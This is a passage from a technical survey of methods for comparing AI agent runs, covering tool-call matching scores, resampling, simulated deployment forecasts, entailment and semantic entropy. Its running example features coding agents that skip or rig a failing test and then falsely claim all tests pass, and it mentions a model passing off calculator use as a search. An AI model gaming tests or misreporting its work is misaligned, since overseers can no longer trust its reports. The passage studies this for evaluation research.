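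*CausalFlow* (2026) automates the search for the step that caused a failure. A model proposes several corrected versions of each step, and the software reruns everything after that step. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections leads to success. On its own, this rule can identify the wrong step, because a rerun can succeed by luck. If an uncorrected rerun would succeed 20% of the time, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles chance better because it regenerates a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, although its validation used artificial cases with known causes.

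### Generating only the next action

A cheaper method is to cut a transcript at some point and generate only the next action, many times over. The part before the cut is called the prefix. The result is an estimate of how often the model takes an action in that exact situation, but not of how often it gets into the situation. If h stands for a prefix and b for a behaviour at the next step, then

P(b) = Σₕ P(h) · P(b | h).

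Resampling from one prefix estimates P(b | h), the probability of behavior b given the history h in that prefix. Suppose an agent skips the failing test in 60% of continuations from one prefix, but only 5% of fresh runs reach that prefix. Then 3% of fresh runs reach the prefix and go on to skip the test, and runs that take other paths may also skip it.

Agreement between next actions also seems to predict poorly whether a whole task will succeed. When Bouchard and Chauhan resampled actions from fixed prefixes, agreement predicted success with a score of at most 0.588, where 0.5 is chance. They got stronger signals from whole runs. For each task, they recorded one run at temperature zero and generated three more from the start at 0.7. Resampling from a prefix is probably less informative because the prefix already contains the agent's early choices. If the agent misunderstood the request at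 the start, every continuation may take the same mistaken next step.

### Running old conversations through a new model

Prefixes are more informative when they are a representative sample of real use, because the sample supplies the missing P(h). OpenAI uses this method to forecast how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut recent ChatGPT conversations at randomly chosen user messages and had an unreleased model write the next response. A grading model looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic to check their forecasts.

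Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the planned statistical test found no overall advantage for the method over assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues used a control much like ZenML's. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its actual rates. Since the model and the source of the conversations were the same, the difference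 had to come mainly from the replay environment. This difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that have since changed, and giving an untested model access to live systems can be dangerous. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used 120,000 recorded runs of coding agents based on GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. Another model invented the tool results and could consult the original run, the code repository and a database of earlier tool calls. This information raised the simulation's realism score from 11.6% to 49.5%. A score of 50% means that a model trying to tell simulated runs from real ones does no better than guessing.

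Researchers outside OpenAI can apply the method to public conversations, but with less accuracy. Forecasts from the public WildChat collection were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. With either source, the simulation stops after one response and leaves out how users would react to the new model. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

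## How can tool calls be compared when order, timing and arguments differ?

In the skipped-test example, run B has one more call than run A and a slightly different edit, while run D uses the same tools as run A but changes a different file. Some comparison methods require identical calls in the same order, and others check only which tools were used. The differences a method ignores determine whether it groups A with B, with D or with neither.

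### Exact and partial matching

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four ways to match a run against a reference run. In the table, X stands for the calls in the run and R for the calls in the reference.

| Mode | Condition | A bad run that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | X and R are the same calls in the same order | One with a false closing message |
| Unordered | X and R are the same calls in any order | One that authorises a payment and only then looks up the policy |
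| Superset | X includes every call in R | One that follows the reference and then deletes a database |
| Subset | X includes no call that is missing from R | One that does nothing |

Strict mode also requires the messages to come in the same order, but their wording can differ. Unordered mode suits tasks whose steps can come in either order, such as LangChain's example of an agent that checks the weather and the events in a city.

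By default, two calls are equal only if they use the same tool with the same arguments. With A as the reference, C passes in every mode, and B and D fail in every mode. B fails even in superset mode because its skip marker contains the word "flaky", so B doesn't include A's exact edit.

Developers can change how the software compares arguments. If they ignore arguments, D passes in every mode and B still fails in strict and unordered mode, but someone investigating tampering with tests would want B to pass and D to fail. A better rule for that purpose compares the path of an edited file and ignores the new text. B then passes in superset mode and D fails in all four modes. The rule would also accept a run in which the agent edited the test file to correct a mistake, so a match means that the agent changed the test, but not necessarily that it disabled the test.

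### Scores based on tool names

A yes-or-no match treats a run with one extra call the same as a run with nothing in common. Scores between 0 and 1 give partial credit. Yagubyan uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, and applies it to the names of the tools:

similarity(X, Y) = 1 − distance(X, Y) / max(|X|, |Y|)

Here |X| is the number of calls in X. A and D have the same tool names in the same order, so they score 1. Turning A into B takes one insertion, and the longer run has four calls, so A and B score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The score for a group of runs is the average over every pair, so ten runs require 45 comparisons.

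Bouchard and Chauhan use the same formula and three looser ones:

- **First action:** 1 if both runs start with the same tool, otherwise 0.
- **Set overlap:** |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|, where S and T are the sets of tools that the two runs use.
- **Usage frequency:** 1 − JSD(p, q), where p(v) and q(v) are the shares of each run's calls that go to tool v.

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With m = (p + q)/2, it equals ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m). It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for runs that have no tools in common. In A, each of the three tools accounts for a third of the calls. In B, running the tests accounts for half and the other two tools for a quarter each, which gives a score of 0.98. (Bouchard and Chauhan also count messages to the user as actions, which these figures leave out.)

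The looser scores can miss serious differences. Suppose one agent looks up a contact and sends an email, and another does both steps twice. Set overlap and usage frequency are both 1, although the second agent sent two emails instead of one. Edit distance does better, with a score of 0.5. The first-action score can exaggerate small differences. It is 0 for A and B only because the agent in B ran the tests before it read the program.

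All four formulas ignore arguments, which a model judge could take into account. They therefore all give A and D a perfect score.

### Scores based on arguments

Yagubyan compares arguments separately. Each call becomes a set of name–value pairs, such as path = src/x, and the runs are lined up by step number. If f(xᵢ) is the set of pairs at step i of run X, the score for that step is

|f(xᵢ) ∩ f(yᵢ)| / |f(xᵢ) ∪ f(yᵢ)|

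and the overall score is the average over the steps that both runs reach. Suppose that reading a file takes a path, editing takes a path and a text, and running tests takes a scope. A and D agree fully at steps 1 and 3 and not at all at step 2, so they score 2/3, or 0.67. A and B score 0. B's extra test run at the start shifts every later call by one place, so the formula compares A's read with B's test run, A's edit with B's read, and A's test run with B's edit.

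The result changes if the calls are first matched by tool name. A and B then agree fully on the read and the final test run. Their edits have the same path but different text, so they share one of three distinct pairs. The average is (1 + 1/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78, which puts B closer to A than D is. But this average leaves out B's extra call. If that call counts as a complete mismatch, the score falls to 0.58 and D is again closer to A.

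| Measure | A and B | A and D |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0 | 1 |
| Set overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Usage frequency | 0.98 | 1 |
| Edit distance over tool names | 0.75 | 1 |
| Arguments, lined up by step | 0 | 0.67 |
| Arguments, lined up by tool | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Arguments, lined up by tool, extra call counted as 0 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven measures puts B closer to A, and only because of how it treats an extra test run, which has nothing to do with whether the agent switched off the test. The argument scores also weight every argument equally, so a different file path counts as much as a different word in a comment, though only the path matters in this example. Scores like these can help people choose which runs to read, but they can't establish whether two runs show the same behaviour unless the comparison focuses on the arguments that the claim is about.

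Another flaw in Yagubyan's formula is its assumption that calls to different tools never share a name–value pair and so score 0. In coding tasks they often do share one, because reading a file and editing it both take the file's path as an argument. At step 2, the agent reads src/x in B and edits it in D, and the formula counts this as half a match. B therefore scores 0.17 with D and 0 with A. Giving credit only when the tools match would fix this.

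### Which calls can change places?

A comparison should disregard the order of tool calls except where changing it could have made a difference. Two neighbouring calls commute if swapping them leaves both results and the final state unchanged. Two reads commute because neither changes anything. An edit and a test run usually don't, since the tests would run on a different version of the program.

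Programmers face the same problem with software that does several things at once, where the order of events varies from one execution to the next. Ang and Mathur (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages*, look for bugs that appear only in certain orders. They use a theory by the computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz, which starts from a list of independent pairs of actions, meaning pairs that can safely be swapped when they are next to each other. If a and b are independent, then

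w₁ a b w₂ ≡ w₁ b a w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are whatever comes before and after. Two sequences are Mazurkiewicz equivalent if a series of such swaps turns one into the other. For reading and writing data, Ang and Mathur treat two operations as dependent if they touch the same object and at least one of them is a write.

A partial order is another way to describe this. It specifies which calls must come before others and leaves some pairs unordered. In A, the agent reads src/x but edits tests/x, so the read can be swapped with the edit. It can also be swapped with the test run, provided that the tests don't change any files. The only rule is that the edit comes before the test run, which allows three orders. D has the same tool names as A, but the agent reads and edits the same file, so the read must come before the edit and the edit before the test run, which allows only one order.

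In another run, the agent reads the program, runs the tests and then adds the skip marker. This run contains the same calls as A, so unordered matching accepts it. But it isn't equivalent to A, because the agent ran the tests while the faulty test was still enabled. If the agent then says that all tests pass, it contradicts the report it just received, whereas in A the report at least showed no failures.

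Unlike "similar enough", this relation is transitive, so it sorts runs into groups without chaining. It is also strict, and B can never be equivalent to A because B has an extra call and different text in its edit. Ang and Mathur acknowledge that equivalence misses some reorderings that a program could produce. For example, their rule forbids swapping two writes to the same object even if both write the same value. If the list of independent pairs is correct, the errors will therefore be false splits.

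In their programs, two operations can be swapped only if they belong to different threads, the separate strands of work in a program, because a later step in a thread may depend on an earlier one. By contrast, an agent that makes one call at a time is like a single thread, because the model receives each result before it chooses the next call. Swapping two reads in its transcript gives a run that would have had the same effects, but the agent might never have produced that run.

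Someone still has to decide which calls are independent. For tools that read and write files, comparing paths is often enough. Independence is much harder to judge for a tool that can execute any command. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, try to infer it from records of successful runs. In one of their examples, an agent setting up a cloud server must first create a private network. It can then create a subnetwork and a set of security rules in either order, but it must create the rules before applying them and finish all these steps before starting the server.

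The method treats the recorded runs as different orderings of one hidden partial order. It can recognise two steps as independent only if the records include both orders. When the records included both orders for at least 90% of the independent pairs, the inferred ordering rules scored about 0.86 on F1, a measure of agreement with rules written by cloud specialists (1 is perfect). At 80%, the score was 0.41.

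The method erred mostly by adding false dependencies. On a workflow for analysing genetic data, it found 44 of the 48 true dependencies and added 20 false ones. Li and colleagues use the rules to run the steps automatically, so for them a false dependency only slows the workflow down. In a comparison of runs, a false dependency would split runs that should count as the same, and a missed one would merge runs that should count as different.

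Success is also a poor guide to which differences matter for a finding. For a claim about whether an agent checked its work, it matters whether the agent ran the tests before or after editing the program. Comparing runs only by success would miss this difference, because the repair can succeed in either order.

### Matching calls regardless of step

*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of shifted steps by pairing calls wherever they occur. Its 28 tasks combine images with tools, such as finding hazards in a photograph of a building site and putting them into a presentation. The software turns each call into a line of text with its tool name and arguments, and a small language model converts the text into a list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists, so the software can compute a similarity Sᵢⱼ between call i in the reference and call j in the run.

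It considers only pairs that use the same tool. Within each tool, the cost of a pair is 1 − Sᵢⱼ, or a fixed penalty if the similarity is below a threshold. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost, and the software discards pairs below the threshold. Two basic scores follow:

- Recall = matched calls / calls in the reference
- Precision = matched calls / calls in the run

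If A is the reference and the two edits are similar enough to match, B has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75. The extra test run lowers only the precision, so a reader can see that B has one extra call and is missing none. D might score 1 on both if the matching threshold is low, because its edit uses the same tool.

The benchmark scores order separately. It takes every two matched calls that belong to different steps in both runs, and counts how many pairs are reversed:

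order consistency = 1 − reversed pairs / comparable pairs

The order score can depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good matches. B contains two identical test runs, and A's single test run matches either perfectly. If the algorithm picks B's last call, no pair is reversed and the order score is 1, but if it picks B's first call, two of three pairs are reversed and the score is 0.33. It would be sensible to break such ties by choosing the match that best preserves the order.

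The order score ignores the order of calls that the reference puts in the same step. Zhou and colleagues merged calls that could run at the same time into one step when they prepared their references, which stops most harmless swaps from counting as errors. But steps can't express every partial order. A reference based on A would put the read and the edit in step 1 and the test run in step 2. An agent that edits, tests and then reads would lose half its order score, even though its three calls are Mazurkiewicz equivalent to those in A. Two other scores penalise agents that spread one step's calls over several steps or combine calls from different steps.

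GPT-5 had the highest recall of the models tested, at 0.63, but a precision of only 0.26. It made nearly 15 calls per task, compared with an average of about six in the references. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite pattern, with higher precision (0.48) than recall (0.19). A single similarity score would not have shown this contrast. GPT-5's order score was only 0.29, partly because the benchmark multiplies it by recall to stop models from scoring well on a few easy matches. Without that adjustment it would be about 0.46, still no better than calls in random order would get. Since GPT-5 also had the best score for completing the tasks, following the reference order doesn't seem to have been essential.

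### Separating timing from sequence

A slow server can stretch a run from one minute to ten without changing what the agent does, but for some tasks timing is part of the behaviour. At a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments, scientists use code to move samples, change temperatures and trigger detectors. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models write this code. The model's code and a reference version both run in a simulator, which logs every change to the instruments with its new value and the time. The log shows how the instruments reached their final state, which a check on that state alone would miss.

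The software lines up the two logs and calculates the share of changes that match. It then compares the timing of the matched changes only, looking at whether they are evenly paced and take the same total time. For tasks that don't involve temperature, the overall score is

score = 0.8 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score

Where temperature matters, the weights are 0.6 for the match rate and 0.2 each for timing and temperature. The researchers chose these weights because doing the right things matters more than doing them at the right speed. The component scores are more informative than the total, because code that makes every correct change at completely the wrong times scores 0.8, and so does code with perfect timing that gets a quarter of the changes wrong.

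Comparing the effects of tool calls instead of the commands keeps some equivalent runs from being counted as different. When asked to scan a sample, GPT-4o used a different function from the one in the reference. All 94 changes to the instruments matched, and the code scored 0.97 because of a small difference in timing. Comparing function names would have found no match.

The method can still score a valid alternative almost as low as a wrong answer. One task was to measure a sample at 12 points on a grid. The reference returns to the start of each line, whereas GPT-5 moved in a zigzag to save time. Both are acceptable, but only 60% of the changes matched and GPT-5's code scored 0.65. Another model, Athene-v2, confused absolute positions with relative movements and measured the wrong places, yet its score was not much lower, at 0.53. Comparing the positions where the detector took measurements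 would have easily separated the two, so the choice of events to compare can matter more than the choice of formula.

The researchers also report a strict, all-or-nothing score that requires the same sequence and close timing. Two scientists who work with these instruments wrote code for 20 of the harder tasks and corrected it in the simulator. Their average scores were 0.94 and 0.85, but only 55% and 40% of their solutions passed the strict test. The instructions were often ambiguous, for example about where to leave the sample after a scan, so strict matching against a few reference runs rejected about half of the experts' solutions.

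### How consistent are agents in practice?

Yagubyan's study gives the most direct estimate of how much tool calls vary between runs under the same conditions. Across 1,140 runs, tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, and arguments had an average agreement of 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched exactly. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.92 on sequence similarity, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered argument agreement from 0.72 to 0.52.

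The study concludes that agents reliably choose the same tools but vary in how they use them. It probably overstates the variation in use. The argument score pairs calls by step number, so one extra call can reduce it to 0, as it does for A and B. Some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 must therefore come from differences in the tool sequence, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Comparing arguments only between runs with identical tool sequences would keep those differences out of the estimate.

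The link between consistent tool sequences and success (90.2% against 61.2%) also needs caution, because it follows partly from how the study defines success. The marking scheme required particular tools for most tasks, and sometimes a particular order. If half the runs of a task omit a required tool, the similarity falls and those runs automatically count as failures. The link isn't entirely circular, since an agent that always omits the tool could be perfectly consistent and fail every time.

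A similar problem affects the finding that variation in arguments was harmless, because the marking scheme checked many arguments only loosely. In one task, the agent had to email Alice that a meeting had moved to 3pm, and the email only had to contain "3pm". An email saying that the meeting was *not* at 3pm would have passed.

Some of the statistics are puzzling too. The study reports success rates of about 61% and 90% for the lower and upper halves of the similarity range, and the same rates for the lowest and highest thirds. Since the middle third succeeded 77% of the time, the rates for the two halves should be closer together, unless tied scores made the groups very uneven. The reported correlations and p-values are also consistent with a sample of about 75 model-task combinations, but six models and 19 tasks make 114.

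Yagubyan recommends checking the first two calls of each run against a reference, because 60% of first differences occurred there. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so most differences had to come early. In a coding task with 50 calls, checking the first two may reveal much less. Yagubyan also compared whole combinations of model and task, and found that tasks with varied runs fail more often, perhaps because those tasks are harder. A monitor that flags unusual runs needs evidence that the unusual run in a group of ten is the one that failed, which these results don't provide.

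All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Real tools are also less predictable than the study's simulated ones, so an agent that works with live data may well be less consistent than these models were.

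## How can differently worded statements be judged to mean the same?

Runs A and C differ only in their closing messages. Run A ends with a false claim of a repair, and run C ends with an admission that there was none. Software can compare the meaning of the two messages by counting shared words, measuring the distance between numerical representations of them, or using a classifier to test whether one follows from the other.

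### Shared words and embeddings

Rouge-L, a widely used measure of word overlap, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. A common version of the score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The closing messages of A and B share "all tests pass" and have eight words each, so they score 6/16, or 0.38. A and C share "the bug is" and score 0.33, while A and D score 0.31. A's false claim therefore scores as closer to C's admission than to D's false claim. Adding one word to A's message ("The bug is not fixed and all tests pass") reverses its main claim, but the new message still scores 0.94 against the original.

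An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, like the ones Zhou and colleagues used to match tool calls. The embeddings of "the bug is fixed" and "the issue is resolved" would be close together. If u and v are the embeddings of two texts, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

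Texts with related content can still disagree. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example by replacing Paris with Madrid as the capital of France. Across 1,000 pairs, the original and altered answers had an average similarity of 0.91. A threshold low enough to accept ordinary paraphrases would therefore also merge many contradictory answers.

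Hoche and colleagues then trained an embedding model on answers to the same question, so that correct answers moved closer together and incorrect ones moved away from them. The best method using this model detected wrong answers with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method (0.5 is chance). The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for a question like "What is the capital of France?" but not for an agent's report, because two truthful reports of the same work can mention different parts of it.

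### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. A classifier gives the pair one of three labels: entailment if the second must be true whenever the first is, contradiction if they can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. "I repaired the program and ran the tests" entails "I ran the tests", but if the order is reversed, the label is neutral. Two sentences count as equivalent if each entails the other.

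In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used this rule to group a language model's answers. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement. Measured against their hand labels for 300 answers, the classifier was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. People don't always agree on such labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), annotators were unanimous on only 58.3% of the checked pairs, and they agreed least on "neutral".

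Given the task as context, a good classifier should label the closing messages of A, B and D as equivalent, since each reports a repair and passing tests, and label C as contradicting all three. These labels are correct for the messages, but matching self-reports don't show that the agents did the same thing. The agent in D did something different, rigging the program and leaving the test alone.

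Bouchard and Chauhan use a classifier's probabilities instead of its labels to compare final messages. If p(y, z) is the probability that message z contradicts message y, the non-contradiction score of a reference message y against m others is

1 − (1/m) Σⱼ ½ [p(y, zⱼ) + p(zⱼ, y)]

Suppose A is the reference and the contradiction probabilities, in both directions, are 0.02 for B and D and 0.95 for C. The score is then 1 − 0.99/3, or 0.67, mainly because of C's message, the only honest one. The formula also treats unrelated messages as agreeing. "I have looked into the problem" contradicts nothing in A's message, so it would score about as well as B's.

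Mutual entailment is stricter, but it can wrongly separate statements that mean the same when their lengths differ. Hoche and colleagues compared correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital, and the classifiers gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. Kuhn and colleagues found much higher accuracy, probably because they tested ordinary samples of answers rather than pairs chosen to differ in length.

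Ignoring extra detail would reduce these false splits, but sometimes the detail matters. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that answer questions about images, tells a language model to judge entailment by comparing only the core claims and ignoring the level of detail. A judge that does this could match "The bug is fixed and all tests pass, apart from one that I skipped" with A's message, even though A's message hides the skipped test.

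### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to group answers by meaning in order to measure how uncertain a model is. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of the three texts is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the entropy of the two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, is only 0.33 nats. Kuhn and colleagues call the second figure semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method into a test for confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers. One version uses only the number of answers with each meaning, so it works even if the provider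 hides the model's probabilities.

Suppose the closing messages of ten runs form clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Their semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

The entropy would be 0 if all ten messages meant the same and 2.30 if they all meant different things. Clustering mistakes change it considerably. Wrongly merging the two smaller clusters lowers it to 0.67, and wrongly splitting the largest into two groups of three raises it to 1.31.

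Researchers have since found problems with the calculation itself. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports that the original software averaged −ln p over the clusters without weighting each by its probability. For clusters with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unweighted average is 1.34, while the weighted average is 0.90.

The count-based version tends to be too low because a small sample can miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A sample's coverage is usually estimated as 1 minus the share of observations that are alone in their cluster. In the example it is 0.9, and correcting for it raises the entropy to 1.06. When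 McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten answers with a more detailed calculation from 100, their own version of the correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Semantic entropy cannot test whether a statement is true, even with corrections. If an agent falsely claims a repair in all ten runs, the entropy is 0.

### Comparing whole runs by meaning

Semantic entropy compares individual responses, so it doesn't show how differences accumulate over a run. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, apply entailment labels to every action in a run, including tool calls. They compare the first actions of two runs, then the second actions, and so on, and give each pair a distance d:

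- 0 if each action entails the other
- 1 if there is a contradiction in either direction
- 0.5 otherwise

They multiply the distance at each step t by γᵗ and add up the results. The first step is t = 0, and γ is a discount factor below 1, so later differences count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the distances are 0, 0.5 and 1, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.26.

Recursive Semantic Divergence, written U(s, s), is the average of this sum over pairs of independent runs that start from the same state s. A state is the history of messages, tool calls and results. A low value means that the agent tends to act the same way each time it continues from that state.

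The idea comes from bisimulation, a way of comparing states by their futures. In reinforcement learning, where software learns from numerical rewards, two states are bisimilar if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. A graded version defines the distance between states s and t as

d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + γ W(s, t)

where R is the reward and W is the average distance between the states that follow s and those that follow t, paired so as to make this average as small as possible. Abichandani and colleagues replace the difference in rewards with the entailment distance. They also pair the following states at random. With the best possible pairing, each future of a state would be paired with itself, and every state would be at distance 0 from itself. Random pairing gives a positive distance if the agent's behaviour varies, and that variation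 is what they want to measure.

Estimating U directly would take many runs from every state, so a small neural network predicts it from an embedding of the history so far. The network's training target is the discounted sum of the distances over the next three steps, plus its own discounted estimate for everything after that. GPT-4.1 provides the entailment labels. Once trained, the network can score a state without any new runs.

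A low score U limits how often runs can disagree. The chance that the sum for a pair of runs reaches a value δ is at most U/δ. If 1.26 were the average and not just the sum for one pair, at most half of all pairs could reach 2.52. The chance that the first two actions contradict each other is at most U, which is informative only if U is below 1. If U is below 0.25, the agent's next action has a probability of at least 1 − 2U of belonging to a single class of equivalent actions. At U = 0.1, the chance of an immediate contradiction is at most 10%, and one class has at least 80% of the probability.

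### What Recursive Semantic Divergence achieved in tests

Abichandani and colleagues used the score to train small Qwen models, rewarding them for low predicted divergence. They tested the models on airline customer service tasks from τ²-bench and on general tasks from ToolSandbox, such as managing a calendar. For the older Qwen-2.5 models, each benchmark had eight test tasks with eight runs per task. They measured inconsistency mainly by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an agent's progress score divided by its mean.

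This measure fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall, from 0.90 to 0.44, was on ToolSandbox with a 3-billion-parameter model. The only rise, from 0.78 to 0.89, was on τ²-bench with a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers traced that rise to one task on which the trained model failed more often. Average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, so the ratio of standard deviation to average rose even though the results were less spread out.

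The ratio can also fall mainly because an agent gets better at the tasks. With the smaller model on τ²-bench, the ratio fell by 30.9% while average progress rose by 37%. Multiplying the reported averages suggests that the spread itself fell by only about 6%.

In a more direct test, GPT-4.1 compared the actions of the 7-billion-parameter models. Training lowered the divergence from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but left it almost unchanged on τ²-bench (0.873 before and 0.875 after). Ordinary training on expert examples lowered the τ²-bench divergence to 0.800. The method therefore seems to help on some tasks, but so few were tested that it is hard to say which. The average of 0.317 is still above the limit of 0.25, so a state with that score would not be guaranteed to have a dominant class.

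A more basic problem with using the method to decide whether two runs show the same finding is that it pairs actions by position, like Yagubyan's argument score, and doesn't realign runs after an extra or reordered step. In an example from Abichandani and colleagues, one agent books a hotel and then a flight, another books them in the opposite order, and the first two steps both count as contradictions.

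For the skipped-test example, with γ = 0.9 and the closing message as the last action, the likely labels are:

| Runs | Distance at each step | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.73 |
| A and D | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, then a message against a tool call | At least 2.71 |

B is by far the furthest from A, although it is the only other run in which the agent switched off the test and hid that it had done so. A's closest match is C, the honest run, because the contradiction between their messages comes last and is therefore given the least weight.

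The labels are more reliable if a large language model assigns them. GPT-4.1 labelled 97.6% of identical tool calls as equivalent and 93.9% of calls to the same tool with different arguments as contradictory. It also labelled all 695 pairs of calls to different tools as contradictory, which is a loose use of the word, since an agent can run the tests and read a file without conflict. Other large language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on at least 95% of pairs, but DeBERTa-v3-large, a classifier of the kind that Kuhn and colleagues used, agreed on only 41.6%. Classifiers trained on ordinary sentences shouldn't be trusted with tool calls unless someone has tested them on similar data.

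### When equivalent messages contradict each other

The guarantee of a dominant class assumes that actions fall into classes in which every member is equivalent to every other. A classifier's labels don't have to work that way. Take three messages:

- X: "The bug is fixed and every test ran and passed."
- Y: "The bug is fixed and the suite is green."
- Z: "The bug is fixed and the suite is green, with one test skipped."

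A classifier could label "every test passed" and "the suite is green" equivalent, because a green suite suggests that everything passed. It could also label "the suite is green" and "one test was skipped" equivalent, because a suite can be green with a test skipped. But "every test passed" and "one test was skipped" contradict each other, so the labels are not transitive, and no way of sorting the statements into classes can match both labels and still separate the contradictory pair.

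Such inconsistencies were common in older classifiers. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that scored about 90% on a standard benchmark. If one sentence entails a second, and the second contradicts a third, then the first must also contradict the third. When the classifier had made the first two judgments, it failed to make the third about 46% of the time. In their wider tests, when a classifier labelled two sentences as contradictory, it gave a different label about 60% of the time after the sentences were swapped. Additional training on consistency greatly reduced both problems.

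More recent models make similar mistakes on technical text. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about one in ten of the contradictions that language models found between mathematical sentences disappeared when the sentences were swapped.

Evidence about current models and groups of three comes mostly from studies of preferences, where a model judges which of two texts is better. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on summaries of 30 documents. At most 4.1% of groups of three formed a cycle, in which the judge preferred the first summary to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Yet between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle, so cycles can be rare overall and still affect many documents. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which ties caused 85–90% of such inconsistencies. A tie is the closest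 a ranking comes to a verdict of "equivalent", so judgments of equivalence may have the same problem. No published study seems to measure how often this happens with agents' closing messages.

Clustering software must still assign each message to a cluster. Kuhn and colleagues assume transitivity and compare each new answer with only one member of each cluster. If that member is the first one added and the messages arrive in the order Y, X, Z, all three join one cluster and the semantic entropy is 0. If they arrive in the order X, Y, Z, the last message forms its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64.

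Other methods don't depend on the order but make different compromises:

- *VISTA* merges everything linked by a chain of matches, so X, Y and Z end up together.
- *HEDGE* (2025), which looks for false answers about images, also merges along chains but uses a filter for contradictions.
- *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the variety of claims that models make, adds a claim to a cluster if it matches at least one member, and later breaks up large clusters.
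- *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which groups texts by the overall pattern of matches so that a few wrong labels matter less.

Each method produces separate groups, but none can make X and Z agree.

Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can break their assumption. Part of the guarantee holds without it. If U is 0.1, some action must still be equivalent to at least 80% of the agent's possible next actions, though these may not be equivalent to one another. In the example, Y could be that action, equivalent to both X and Z even though X and Z are not equivalent to each other.

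Their separate limit on the effect of labelling errors is less helpful. It equals the worst error in any label times 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 at their discount of γ = 0.8. If the classifier gives even one equivalent pair a distance of 1, the limit is at least 5, which U can't exceed anyway.

Checking every message against one fixed claim, such as "every test ran and passed", avoids this problem, as it does for whole runs. The classifier could still misjudge an ambiguous message such as Y, but the mistake would misplace only that message and couldn't cause X and Z to be grouped together.

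## What can oracles and assertions decide?

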